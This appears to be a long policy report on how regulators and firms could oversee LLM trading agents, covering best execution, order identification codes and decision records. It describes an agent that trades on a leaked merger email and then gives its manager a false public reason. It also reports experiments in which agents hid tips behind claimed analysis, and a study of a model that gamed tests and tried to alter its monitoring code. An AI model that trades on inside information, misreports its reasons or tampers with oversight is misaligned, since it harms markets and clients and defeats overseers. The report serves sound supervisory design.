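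Choosing a benchmark may soon become harder in the United States. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, which generally stops a market from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. An SEC official expected the rule to be abolished in the first quarter of 2027, according to *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). Brokers would still owe best execution, but in *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) FINRA asks whether the best displayed price should remain the main benchmark, or whether short-term averages would suit some orders better.

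### When the broker's agent routes the order

A broker that lets an LLM agent choose venues still owes its clients the same duty of best execution. FINRA's rule bars brokers from transferring that duty to another person, and a model provider that only supplies the software does not take it on.

Under the new EU regulation, the firm's execution policy must describe any automatic routing system and explain how the firm ensures that the system applies the criteria for choosing a venue. For retail orders, only criteria that directly affect the total price and cost may count. A broker can write these criteria into a prompt, but it also needs evidence that the agent follows them. It could run a conventional router on the same orders and investigate those that the two route differently.

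Speed is a more basic obstacle for small orders. US brokers must make every effort to execute a marketable order, one that can trade at once, "fully and promptly". A broker whose agent took four minutes to decide how to execute an ordinary market order would probably breach this duty, even if the price improved in the meantime. The broker has more time with a "not held" order, where the customer gives it discretion over time and price. Institutions often use these orders for large trades, and an LLM agent could reasonably choose how to spread one over the day.

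Some brokers' customer agreements include blanket clauses that treat even retail orders as not held. FINRA is concerned about this practice where customers expect immediate execution, so a broker would take a risk by relying on such a clause to delay orders while its agent processes them.

In a consultation that closed on 25 September 2026, FINRA also asked brokers whether they use AI to handle orders and whether it should issue guidance on this. Another question was whether a router with built-in best-execution logic could count as an order-by-order review. That would be a weak check on an LLM router, because the same system would choose the venue and evaluate the choice.

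### When an adviser's agent chooses the broker

A portfolio manager often sends orders to brokers instead of executing them itself. Under the FCA's rules, the manager must take all sufficient steps to get the best result when it places them, and its policy must name the firms it uses for each class of instrument. An agent can therefore choose among approved brokers, but it should not send an order to a new one it found online. The manager must also monitor the results each broker achieves. The broker owes its own duty for the work it performs, and the FCA does not expect the two firms to duplicate each other's checks.

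The manager's best execution duty covers placing orders that result from its decisions to deal. Time an agent spent deciding whether to buy a share, say four minutes, would fall under the manager's general duties to the client, while the same time spent choosing a broker would fall under best execution. An LLM agent may consider both questions in one passage of reasoning, with no obvious point where the decision ends and execution begins. The manager can create one by making the agent commit to the share and quantity before it considers brokers.

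FINRA's Rule 5310 applies to brokers and their staff, but not to investment advisers. US advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which the SEC interprets to include seeking best execution when the adviser selects the broker. The broker that receives the adviser's order must still comply with Rule 5310.

### When a customer's agent gives the instruction

In the EU and the UK, a broker must follow a client's specific instruction, and doing so satisfies its best-execution duty only for the part of the order the instruction covers. If a customer's agent names the venue but not the timing, the broker still owes best execution on the timing. In the United States, a broker that receives an unsolicited instruction to use a particular market does not have to look for a better one, but it must still handle the order promptly. If the customer directs the order to another FINRA member, that member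 owes best execution when it handles the order.

Most agents that private customers connect leave these choices to the broker. The duty shrinks much further for professional clients with direct market access. Some banks in the FCA's review treated every order sent through such access as a specific instruction. But when a client picked one of the bank's standard algorithms, the banks accepted responsibility for how it performed. The FCA found no problem with either approach.

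An instruction may also come from the broker. Under FCA guidance, a firm should not suggest an instruction, even implicitly, if it ought to know that the client will probably get a worse result. The suggestion might be a preselected button for a human customer, or a line in the description of the broker's order tool, which an agent's model reads before it acts. If that line calls one venue "recommended" and the agent specifies that venue, the broker would struggle to present the choice as the customer's own, or in the United States as unsolicited.

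The customer may not know that the agent gave any instruction. UK firms must warn clients clearly that specific instructions can harm the result, but a customer who read this when opening the account may not connect it with an agent told only to "buy cheaply". The new EU regulation refers to "clear instructions from the client" but does not address software acting for the client. Brokers will probably treat the agent's choice as the customer's, since it arrives through the customer's account. If they do, no firm owes best execution for that choice or for the minutes the agent took before sending the order.

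### What execution records reveal about an agent

At most of the banks in the FCA's review, clients' specific instructions were the most common reason trades fell outside the bank's tolerance. One bank responded by monitoring these trades more closely to find clients whose instructions were hurting their own results. A broker could do the same for agents if it can tell which agent sent each order.

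Persistent poor timing shows up in prices before and after trades. If a share's price regularly rises while the agent deliberates and falls back after the purchase, the agent is buying late and paying a temporarily high price.

A firm can easily see that an agent favours one venue, but it is harder to judge whether the bias is justified. An agent might send 80% of its orders to venue A at an average cost of 3 basis points, when its orders on venue B cost 1. On a purchase of €500,000, the difference is €100. The agent may have a good reason, such as sending its most difficult orders to A, or an arbitrary one, such as A coming first in a list. The firm can find out by assigning one order in ten to a venue at random and comparing their costs. FINRA (2025) lists routing logic not based on execution quality among the failings it has found at brokers.

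A check that grades each order separately can miss needless trading. If an agent buys and sells the full value of a €5,000 account every trading day, at a cost of 3 basis points each way, every order would pass a tolerance of 5 basis points. But over 250 days the costs would reach about €750, or 15% of the account. The firm sees this only if it adds up the costs for each account. Even then, best-execution rules cover how a firm carried out an order, not whether the order was worth placing.

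The firm should check the agent's explanations of its outliers against market data, as compliance staff at one bank in the FCA's review did with traders' explanations. Compliance teams at some other banks lacked the data and relied on the trading desk. Most banks rarely concluded from their checks that they had failed to deliver best execution, so an agent's clean record may reflect weak checks more than good execution.

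### Abuse that gets the client a good price

The sale price in the first section's spoofing example was 20 basis points better than the benchmark, the highest genuine bid. The buyer's broker would see nothing wrong either, because its client paid the lowest price on offer. A firm that selected its agents by execution cost alone would favour one that spoofed.

Insider trading also passes a best-execution check, since an agent that buys at the market price the day before a takeover bid has executed its order well. Herding passes too. In the earlier example of a thousand customers with the same agent, an order that arrives when the price is $10.90 and fills at $10.90 has no shortfall by the broker's measure.

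Unusually good results can still provide a lead. One bank in the FCA's review investigated the trades that most exceeded expectations as well as those that fell furthest short. A €10 gain on one small sale would not stand out, but an agent that beat the benchmark on hundreds of sales would. To investigate, the analyst would need the agent's cancelled orders as well as its completed trades.

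## Tracing an order to an agent and a responsible person

An investigator tracing a suspicious order starts with the codes attached to it. On conventional markets in the EU and the United States, these codes nearly always lead to an account holder. They contain much less information about the software that chose the order, and no field identifies the language model that software uses.

### From an order to a name in the European Union

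Suppose a regulator finds the pattern in the first section's spoofing example, a false order for 5,000 shares that the trader cancelled and a real sale of 500. RTS 24 (2017/580) requires each trading venue to keep details of every order, including cancelled ones, and provide them to the regulator on request. RTS 22, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), specifies what investment firms must report about each completed transaction. The sale therefore appears in both the venue's records and the firm's transaction reports, but the false order appears only in the venue's records.

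Both regulations have fields for the client, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within a firm, and the one that decided how to execute it. The table shows what a transaction report would normally contain if an LLM agent had chosen the order.

| Field | Trading firm's own agent | Portfolio manager's agent, trading for a client | Private customer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer or seller | The firm | The manager's client | The customer |
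| Decision maker for the client | Blank | The manager | Blank |
| Investment decision within the firm | The firm's code for the agent | The manager's code for the agent | Blank |
| Execution within the firm | The firm's code for a trader or algorithm | The broker's code for a trader or algorithm | The broker's code for its router |

A company appears under its legal entity identifier, an international registration code. A person appears under a country code and a national identifier or, if none is available, a code built from their name and date of birth. Transaction reports also give a private client's full name and date of birth, so the regulator may already have the client's name for the sale. The venue's record of the false order may instead show AGGR, meaning that a firm combined several clients' orders, or PNAL, meaning that the firm had not yet allocated the order to clients. The regulator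 then has to ask the firm who the clients were.

RTS 22 requires codes for algorithms because, according to its recitals, persons or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse". The firm invents the code, so an outsider who reads "A17" learns only that some algorithm at that firm made the decision. The investigator then asks the firm what A17 is and who runs it, and RTS 6 requires the firm to be able to answer.

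When a trader approves an order that an agent drafted, the execution field holds only one code, so the firm decides, by criteria set in advance, whether the person or the algorithm was primarily responsible. If a firm always names the approving trader, the field would never show the agent's involvement, even though ESMA regards the order as algorithmic trading.

Orders often pass through several firms. A manager can send the broker the client's identity and the code for the person or algorithm behind the decision, if the broker agrees to report them or pass them on. Without that agreement, each firm files its own report and the regulator has to connect them. The execution field can contain NORE, a default value meaning that the client or someone else outside the firm decided how to execute the order. In an ESMA example where one firm uses another's execution algorithm, one report contains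 the algorithm's code and another contains only NORE.

ESMA consulted on amendments to RTS 22 and RTS 24 but decided in June 2025 to propose none, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025). It preferred to review the EU's overlapping reporting regimes together. ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026), published in July, recommends a gradual move to a single framework in which firms report each transaction once. According to CMS's *ESMA* (2026), ESMA has not yet considered which fields the new reports should contain, and the next steps depend on changes to legislation. The redesign would be a convenient time to add a field for AI agents, although its main purpose is to reduce the reporting burden.

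### US shares and options

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) follows each order for US shares and options from broker to broker and exchange to exchange. It identifies the account by a Firm Designated ID and the customer by a CAT Customer ID.

To create the customer code, the broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into an interim value and sends only that value to a separate part of CAT. CAT then converts it into the final code, which the broker never sees. The same person has the same customer code at every broker, so if a spoofer sends the false order through one broker and the real one through another, FINRA can connect the two orders even though the account codes differ.

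Neither code reveals the customer's name. CAT was originally meant to hold names, addresses and birth years, but in February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting them for most US individuals. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) extended the exemption in January to all customers, including companies and foreigners, and provided for deleting the data already stored. The SEC had concluded that the benefit of holding personal details no longer justified the security risk, since a regulator can use the account code to get the name from the broker. This adds a small delay in a case with one suspect, but in the earlier example of a thousand customers with the same agent, investigators would need a thousand names, perhaps from several brokers.

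CAT defines a customer as the account holder or any other person from whom the broker may accept trading instructions for the account. A human adviser with authority to trade would therefore count as a customer. An LLM agent is not a person, so its orders carry only the codes of the customer who connected it.

CAT has a mark for algorithms, ALG, but it concerns how a broker should handle an order. According to CAT NMS Plan's *How should Industry Members populate handling instructions*, brokers use it when an order comes with an instruction to work it through a trading algorithm, for example to buy at the average price over a period. They must not put it on the smaller orders that the algorithm then sends out. A person's order to buy at the average price therefore gets the mark, but an LLM agent's order to buy 100 shares at the market price does not, even if the agent decided on the trade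 by itself.

Separate accounts for agents could partly make up for this. If a broker keeps agents in dedicated accounts, as Robinhood does, FINRA could ask for a list of those accounts and pick out their orders in CAT.

Recent changes to CAT have aimed to make it cheaper and less intrusive. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts CAT's annual cost at over $248 million in the original 2025 budget, compared with a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved further cost-saving changes, which Deloitte's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan Related to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes as preserving CAT's core regulatory functions. CAT is due to drop some types of quote event on 7 December 2026, according to CAT NMS Plan's *Planned IM Tech Spec Updates*.

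On 20 November the SEC proposed taking direct control of CAT from the exchanges and FINRA, funding it with money from Congress and cutting its annual costs by more than $100 million. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that brokers would submit substantially the same information as now. The change is therefore unlikely to bring back names or add a mark for AI agents. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

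Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the proposal would also require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. That is precise enough to match an order with the log of an agent that takes several seconds to decide. But the rule would apply only to firms, and a private customer's agent may keep its log on a home computer with an inaccurate clock.

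### Marks on futures orders

Futures exchanges keep their own audit trails. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, requires each order to be marked as manual or automated. An order counts as automated if a system generates or routes it without human intervention, which includes orders from an LLM agent that trades alone. Each order also carries an operator ID, which for an automated system identifies the person or team in charge of it.

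An investigator can therefore trace a human operator more directly from a futures order than from an EU algorithm code. But the automated mark is the same for an LLM agent and a simple program that buys whenever a price falls. The mark may also be wrong if an agent uses a broker's website through a browser, since the broker's system could treat the clicks as a person's. European venues must be able to use information from their members to identify which orders are algorithmic and which algorithm was behind each one.

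### Where the trail breaks

RTS 22 requires a separate identification code for each set of program code or trading strategy that makes up an algorithm. If a firm edits an agent's prompt, the program code stays the same, and the firm has to judge whether the strategy has changed. Suppose a firm registers an agent as A17 in January, then changes the model twice and the standing instructions 30 times by June. If it treats none of these changes as a new strategy, up to 33 configurations will have traded under A17. An investigator who finds suspicious orders from March can identify the agent but not the configuration that produced them.

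When a private customer trades through an agent, even the agent is missing from the data. A customer who bought shares on a tip could blame the agent, and an honest customer whose agent misbehaved would struggle to show who made the decision. The broker's connection logs may show whether it was the customer or the agent, but only if the agent used the broker's official tools.

Sub-agents create a different problem. Suppose a firm's agent assigns one sub-agent to sell 500 shares and another to build a large position in the same share. Both send orders through the parent's connection and under the parent's code. If the buying sub-agent cancels its order just after the other one sells, the records look like spoofing by a single trader, although the sub-agents may have had no information about each other's orders. The parent may also have planned the sequence. An investigator cannot tell these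 cases apart without knowing which sub-agent sent which order.

The codes also don't show when different firms use the same model. Each firm invents its own codes, so five firms running one provider's model might call their agents A17, LLM-2, 0093, FALCON and X. If all five sell at once after a faulty model update, a regulator will see five unrelated algorithms and must ask every firm which model it was using.

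### A named sponsor for every agent

The AFM proposes that every agent that can submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", who would be a natural or legal person. Any sub-agent would inherit the regulatory status of its parent. For example, if the parent's trading fell under RTS 6, its owner could not avoid those rules by having the parent create another agent to place the orders.

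This would change little for a regulated firm, because ESMA already expects every trading algorithm to have a trader in charge. It would also change little for a private customer if the sponsor were the account holder, whose identity the broker already has. It would help more where an agent trades from its own blockchain wallet, if someone could make the wallet's owner register.

The AFM does not say who should be the sponsor when one company builds an agent, another supplies the model and a customer deploys the agent. An operator might also name a shell company with no money or staff as the sponsor. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring the sponsor to have the power to stop the agent. The law would still have to determine what the sponsor is liable for.

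If sub-agents inherit their parent's code, the code does not identify which of them sent an order. Each sub-agent would need its own extension of that code, such as A17-1 or A17-2. The software would also have to verify that the sub-agent belongs to the parent, since the AFM warns that agents have accepted fabricated claims of authority. A parent could issue each sub-agent a digitally signed credential, which the order system would check before accepting an order. If one firm's agent hired another firm's agent, the second agent would still have two possible sponsors.

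### Tags for the model and instructions

A more detailed tag could identify the configuration behind each order. The firm would give separate codes to the model version, the standing instructions and the instruction for the current task, and keep a table of what each code meant. With a shared list of model codes, a regulator could immediately find the orders of all five firms in the example. A single combined code would change with every new instruction, so orders from the same model would look unrelated.

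Some of the technical groundwork exists. The FIX Trading Community maintains the message standard that many brokers and exchanges use for electronic orders. Its page *Algorithmic Trading & AI* refers to recommended practices for uniquely identifying algorithms and for certificates. According to A-Team Insight's *FIX Trading Community Introduces New Recommended Practices for Algorithm Testing and Certification*, the certificates contain an identifier and technical specifications, and firms can share them with regulators. The organisation also has a message field for the behaviour or configuration the executing firm selected for an order. The field is meant for trials of different settings, but a similar one could identify an agent's configuration.

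Storing the tags would be cheap, because LLM agents send relatively few orders. Changing the reporting software at every broker and venue would cost more, at a time when ESMA and the SEC are trying to make reporting cheaper. Firms would also object if competitors could see the tags and use them to anticipate an agent's trades. Regulators could avoid this by keeping the tags out of public market data, as they do with client codes.

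Tags that name the model behind an order are harder to keep accurate when private customers run their own agents. A broker can usually see which application has connected to its server, but it cannot easily verify which model made the decision. A customer who runs the software at home could enter any model name. Tags would be reliable sooner for agents that the broker supplies, such as Robinhood's in-app agents, because the broker chooses their models.

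### Registration before trading

Registration would put an agent's description on file before it traded. India already requires this for some algorithms, but a register of every LLM agent would be much larger. Spending only 30 minutes reviewing each of Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agent accounts would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 55 full-time staff.

Firms may also resist giving details to the government. In 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required some algorithmic futures traders to register and keep their source code available for inspection. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. An agent's standing instructions could be just as valuable and much easier to copy.

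A narrower register is more practical. It could cover companies that offer the same agent to many customers, with one entry for each product and major version. This would help investigators when a commercial agent is faulty, but it would miss agents that customers set up themselves, a gap that may also arise in India. A deliberate manipulator would have an obvious reason to use an unregistered agent.

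### Which questions the data can answer

| Question | Agent of an EU trading firm | Private customer's agent in the EU | Agent trading US shares | Agent trading US futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account was it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a request to the broker | Yes, from exchange and broker records |
| Which system chose the order? | Usually, through the firm's algorithm code | No | No, though a separate account may give a clue | Partly, through the automated mark and operator ID |
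| Which model and instruction did it use? | No | No | No | No |

These answers apply to orders that went through a regulated broker or venue. On a decentralised exchange, an investigator may have only a wallet address and be unable to answer even the question about the account.

Of the three remedies, detailed tags would help most in identifying the system and model, and they are most feasible for regulated firms. For private customers, a simple mark on orders that arrive through a broker's agent connection would be a cheaper first step. No tag would contain the instruction, so an investigator would still have to get it from the deployer, the broker or the model provider, if any of them had kept it.

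## Recording why an agent traded

Investigators can use the codes attached to an order to find the firm behind an agent, but the reason for the order is in text that no venue or regulator routinely receives. Financial firms must keep their order records and many of their messages for three to seven years. The rules are written for people who explain their decisions to one another in calls and emails, and none expressly mentions the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model output behind an LLM agent's order.

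### What the law makes firms keep

MiFIR, in the table below, is the regulation that accompanies MiFID II. The UK has kept its own versions of the EU rules.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | What they keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFIR, Article 25 | Investment firms and venues | Details of every order; firms also keep every transaction | Five years |
| MiFID II, Article 16(7) | Investment firms | Calls and electronic communications about own-account trades and client orders | Five years, or seven if the authority asks |
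| RTS 6, Article 5 | Firms that trade by algorithm | Material changes to trading software | The article sets no period |
| RTS 6, Article 28 | High-frequency firms | Each order, in a standard format | Five years |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | US brokers | Order memoranda and business communications | Three years |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | US brokers | Daily record of purchases and sales | Six years |
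| SEC Rule 204-2 | US investment advisers | Order memoranda, and written communications about advice and orders | Five years |

Article 28, in the chapter *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions*, requires high-frequency firms to record each order immediately after submitting it. The format, reproduced in the FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*, includes the decision-maker codes already described. Few LLM agents will come under this article, because EU law counts a system as high-frequency only if it has a fast connection and averages at least two messages a second in one instrument, or four across a venue. An agent that makes 400 decisions in an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day averages one about every 76 seconds. Little information is lost when Article 28 doesn't apply, because MiFIR requires the firm to keep records of the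 same orders anyway.

Article 17 of MiFID II lets the authority demand a description of the firm's algorithmic trading strategies, their parameters or limits, and the main risk controls. RTS 6 also requires the firm to record material changes. Together, these rules should leave evidence of a new model version or rewritten standing instructions, but they leave no evidence of what the agent read on a particular morning.

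In the United States, a broker's order memorandum shows the terms of the order, the account and the times of receipt and entry. If a customer entered the order electronically, the broker must note that too. An adviser's memorandum must also identify the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed the order, a requirement that is hard to apply if an agent did both. Advisers must keep their records in a readily accessible office for the first two years, according to InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026).

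These order records all show what someone ordered, when and for whom, but none has a field for the reason. The AFM nevertheless reads RTS 6 as requiring firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions afterwards. The wording only partly supports this reading. Article 13 requires surveillance systems that can replay orders and trades, but replaying the order book does not recover the email an agent read before it bought. Article 16(6) of MiFID II may be the better basis. It requires firms to keep records of all services, activities and transactions, and those records must be sufficient for supervisors to check compliance. An authority could argue that an LLM agent's order record is insufficient without the agent's inputs, but there is no clear ruling either way.

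### Whether prompts and outputs are records

US brokers face the same doubt more acutely, because Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep all communications "relating to its business as such". As of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether a prompt or its output counts as such a communication, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026).

In June, *AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, set out arguments for and against retaining prompts. One argument against is that a prompt resembles a search query or a spreadsheet command more than a message, since communication normally takes place between people. Another is that the rule mentions "inter-office memoranda", which may imply that it covers few other one-sided texts. In favour of retention, a prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may review it, and FINRA already holds firms responsible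 for communications that AI generates. Prompts would also show an examiner how the firm reached a decision, which is much of the purpose of keeping records.

A broker whose compliance officer uses ChatGPT to draft a procedure could argue that the chat concerns compliance and not the broker's "business as such". That argument is much weaker for a trading agent, whose prompts are about buying and selling securities. In February 2026, a federal court in Illinois also rejected one firm's claim that the phrase was too vague to enforce.

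The answer probably differs for each part of an agent's session. A message from the agent to its manager looks like an internal memorandum. A tool call that places an order duplicates the order memorandum. A forwarded email is clearly a communication received by the broker, but an article the agent fetched from the web is hard to describe as one.

Whether a broker must record a customer's prompts depends on whose agent the customer uses. Rule 17a-3 covers instructions to buy or sell as well as orders. If a customer tells a broker's in-app agent to buy after every 2% fall, the broker has arguably received an instruction and must record its terms. If the customer types the same words into an outside application, the broker receives only the resulting orders.

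*Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), by SIFMA, the main US securities trade association, asks the SEC to exclude "any inputs into and outputs from" AI tools from the communications rules, arguing that they are not communications between natural persons. It also asks the SEC to limit retention to certain messages with clients and other outsiders. SIFMA's complaint about past enforcement is reasonable. The SEC brought more than 90 cases over messages that firms' staff sent through unapproved channels, with penalties of over $2.2 billion, and two SEC commissioners objected that the cases revealed no other substantive violations. The proposed exclusion makes sense for an automatic meeting summary, but it would also cover the text that led an agent to spend a client's money.

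The SEC's latest rulemaking agenda includes possible changes to brokers' record-keeping, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. Until the SEC acts, Diamond and Sheridan suggest that cautious firms restrict staff to approved AI platforms that preserve prompts and outputs.

### Why the EU AI Act does not fill the gap

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically so that people can trace how the systems operated, a kind of duty that financial law lacks. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and deploy these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation they maintain under financial services law.

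These duties do not apply to algorithmic trading. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, including AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Trading is not on the list, and ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use. The Act will therefore require a bank to log how an AI system assesses a private customer's loan application, but not how one trades shares.

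The European Commission reviews the list every year. It can add a use on its own only if the use falls within an area the annex already covers and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Market manipulation fits that test poorly, so adding trading agents to the list would probably require new legislation.

The logging duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

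One part of the Act, Article 50, can apply to a trading agent now. If the agent converses with customers, Article 50 may require a disclosure that they are dealing with AI, but that disclosure does not record why the agent traded.

### A leaked email at 09:31

Suppose an investment firm runs its own agent on a commercial model. At 09:31 the agent opens an email that someone outside the firm sent by mistake. The email reveals a merger. At 09:32 the agent buys 500 shares in the target. At 09:40 it reports to its manager that it bought them because of strong sales figures, which were public. The table compares the duties of an EU firm with those of a US broker trading on its own account.

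| Time | Evidence | Who holds it | Must an EU firm keep it? | Must a US broker keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:31 | The email | The firm | Doubtful, since it concerns no order; five years if it counts | Probably, for three years |
| 09:31 | Log of the agent opening it | The firm or its email supplier | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| 09:31 | Full text given to the model | The firm, if its software saves it; perhaps the model provider | No specific rule | Unsettled; three years if it is a communication |
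| 09:32 | The model's reasoning | The provider; the firm may receive all, part or none | No specific rule | Unsettled |
| 09:32 | The tool call | The firm, if its software saves it | Only the order details | Only the order details |
| 09:32 | The order and trade | The firm, any broker it used and the venue | Yes, five years | Yes, three years for the order and six for the daily record |
| 09:40 | The report to the manager | The firm | Probably, for five years | Probably, for three years |
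| Later | An analyst's notes on an alert | The firm | Yes, five years | Five years if the firm files a suspicious activity report |

The bidder announces the merger three weeks later, and an investigator writes to the firm after six months. If the firm has deleted everything that no rule clearly requires it to keep, the investigator will find the order and a report that gives an innocent reason for it. The email may survive too, but among thousands of others, with nothing to show that the agent opened it. The records most likely to survive support the false explanation, because no rule clearly requires the firm to keep the evidence against it.

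SIFMA's proposal would make this worse in the United States. The broker would no longer have to keep the text given to the model. It probably would not have to keep the incoming email or the report to the manager either, because none of the three is a message to a customer.

If the agent belonged to a private customer, no record-keeping rule would apply to the customer. The broker would have the order and perhaps the tool calls. The email would be in the customer's mailbox and the reasoning in a conversation on an AI company's service, and the customer might be able to delete both.

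### Why a full log may not settle the reason

Even if the firm had saved everything, the log would prove that the email was in the model's context when it placed the order, but not that the email caused the purchase.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than the report at 09:40 because it comes before the order and the model did not write it for the manager. But a model generates its reasoning word by word, just as it generates its answers, so the text may leave out inputs that affected the decision. The reasoning at 09:32 might discuss only the sales figures even if the agent would not have bought without the email. In the 2026 experiments by Onyame and colleagues, agents that had traded on a tip attributed their trades to public analysis, and Shkolnikov's models described choices they had made only when someone asked.

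The AFM concludes that language-model outputs should not serve as evidential records unless a person has reviewed them and can trace them to source data. It was writing about models that help with compliance and reporting, but its conclusion applies even more strongly to an agent whose own conduct is in question. The AFM also cites an Anthropic study in which a model learned to end programs early so that tests appeared to succeed. The model then concealed this and tried to modify the code that monitored it, which suggests that a log the agent can edit is poor evidence.

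A firm may never see some of an agent's reasoning, because providers of commercial models often return only a summary of it, partly to stop competitors from copying their models. The AFM warns that firms may be unable to reconstruct decisions if their suppliers do not offer enough logging, version control or access to source data.

Investigators can also rerun the decision with the email removed, if the model is still available. A provider may withdraw a model version within a year or two, while the order record is kept for five years. Rerunning the decision on the successor shows only what a different model would do. A firm that uses an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights.

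Even the original model may decide differently when rerun. Most systems choose each word partly at random. If the firm turns this off, results can still vary, because the provider's servers process requests in changing groups, which changes how the calculations are rounded. A tiny numerical difference can alter one word, and every later word depends on that word. The rerun must also use the saved tool results, since a live search would now return news of the merger.

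An earlier example of such a rerun showed a clear difference, with 45 purchases in 50 runs against 6, but results can be much closer. Suppose the agent buys in 28 of 50 runs with the email and 20 of 50 without it. The difference is 16 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 35, so chance could explain it. If 400 runs of each kind gave the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 9 and 23 points, and the email would clearly have had an effect.

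That still leaves the purchase at 09:32 unexplained. The agent buys 56% of the time with the email and 40% without it. If the email never discourages a purchase, the share of purchases that would not have happened without it is:

(56 − 40) / 56 = 29%

The investigator can show that the email made the agent more likely to buy, but on these figures the agent would probably have made this purchase anyway. Whether a breach requires the information to have caused the trade is a legal question.

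A longer log can make the analysis harder. If the agent had 40 documents in its context and the investigator tests the effect of removing each one at the usual 5% significance level, about two will appear to matter by chance alone. Removing one document may also show no effect because another contains the same secret. For example, if the agent saved a note about the merger before it placed the order, the investigator would have to remove both the note and the document it came from.

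### A minimum decision record

The AFM proposes that documentation for self-learning trading algorithms include at least the model's versions, its retraining history, changes to its objective and a log of interventions. These records describe how the system developed, but would not show that it had read an email. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version they used and when. These would reveal more about an individual decision. Fu adds retrieved documents and tool calls to these records.

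The three lists combined give a workable minimum record. The table completes that record for the leaked-email case and adds three items that an investigator would need to link the record to the order and rerun the decision.

| Item | Entry in the leaked-email case |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's dated version, in use since 1 March |
| Retraining history | None by the firm; the provider's notice of its last update |
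| Objective and standing instructions | Full text; the head of the desk last changed it on 2 March |
| Interventions | Nobody approved, changed or stopped the order |
| Inputs | The prompt, saved notes and 40 documents, including the email, with the source and arrival time of each |
| Outputs | Everything the model returned at 09:32, and the report at 09:40 |
| Tool calls and results | The email search, the price request, the order and its confirmation |
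| Order number (added) | The number under which the venue recorded the order |
| Settings (added) | Those that control randomness and the length of the reasoning |
| Clock (added) | One synchronised time source for the email system, the agent and the order system |

The software that passes text between the model and its tools should write this record, because all the text goes through it. The agent should not have permission to change or delete entries. A suitable standard already exists for US brokers, who must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with an audit trail from which an examiner can recreate the original.

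A firm should keep every session in which the agent trades or changes its memory, because a note saved in one session can carry a secret into a later one. Keeping these records for five years would match the EU's rule for orders. A US broker would have good reason to do the same, since the three-year US minimum may run out before an investigation ends.

A broker can keep the whole record for agents it supplies. For an outside agent, it can save the tool calls, the name of the connecting application and the order number. The broker could require the agent to send a reason with each order, but that would produce more statements like the one at 09:40.

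### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storage is cheap. Suppose an agent calls the model five times per decision, with 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per call. At roughly four bytes per token, each call takes 200 kilobytes and each decision takes one megabyte. The estimates below assume 250 trading days a year and a storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

| | One firm's agent | A broker with 200,000 agent accounts |
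|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 400 | 5 per account |
| New data a year | 100 gigabytes | 250 terabytes |
| Retention | Five years | Three years |
| Total stored | 500 gigabytes | 750 terabytes |
| Cost once full | $10 a month | $15,000 a month, or about $0.90 per account a year |

The real figures could be much lower, because most of the text repeats from one call to the next and the software could store each document once. Also storing an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters would add about 140 gigabytes, or less than $3 a month.

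The industry's objection on cost is more about labour. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* says that firms spend resources storing, processing, reviewing and producing "vast quantities of low-value data". Review is expensive because FINRA's supervision rule requires firms to review correspondence and internal communications, and classing every prompt as a communication could extend that work to millions of machine-generated texts. Regulators could avoid this by putting decision records in a separate category that firms must keep but need to read only when an alert or a request makes them relevant.

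Privacy is a harder objection. An agent's context may include emails from people who do not know the agent exists, and a private customer may mention debts or an illness while asking for investment ideas. EU data protection law allows firms to keep only the personal data they need, for no longer than they need it. An explicit rule requiring decision records would give firms a clear legal basis for keeping them. Without one, a firm that keeps them voluntarily has to justify doing so by weighing its own interests against those of the people in the records. Firms could also encrypt the records, restrict who can open them, and delete them automatically when the retention period ends.

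In the leaked-email case, the record also contains inside information. If traders or their technical staff can read the record, that information leaks a second time, so the firm should keep it where only compliance staff can open it.

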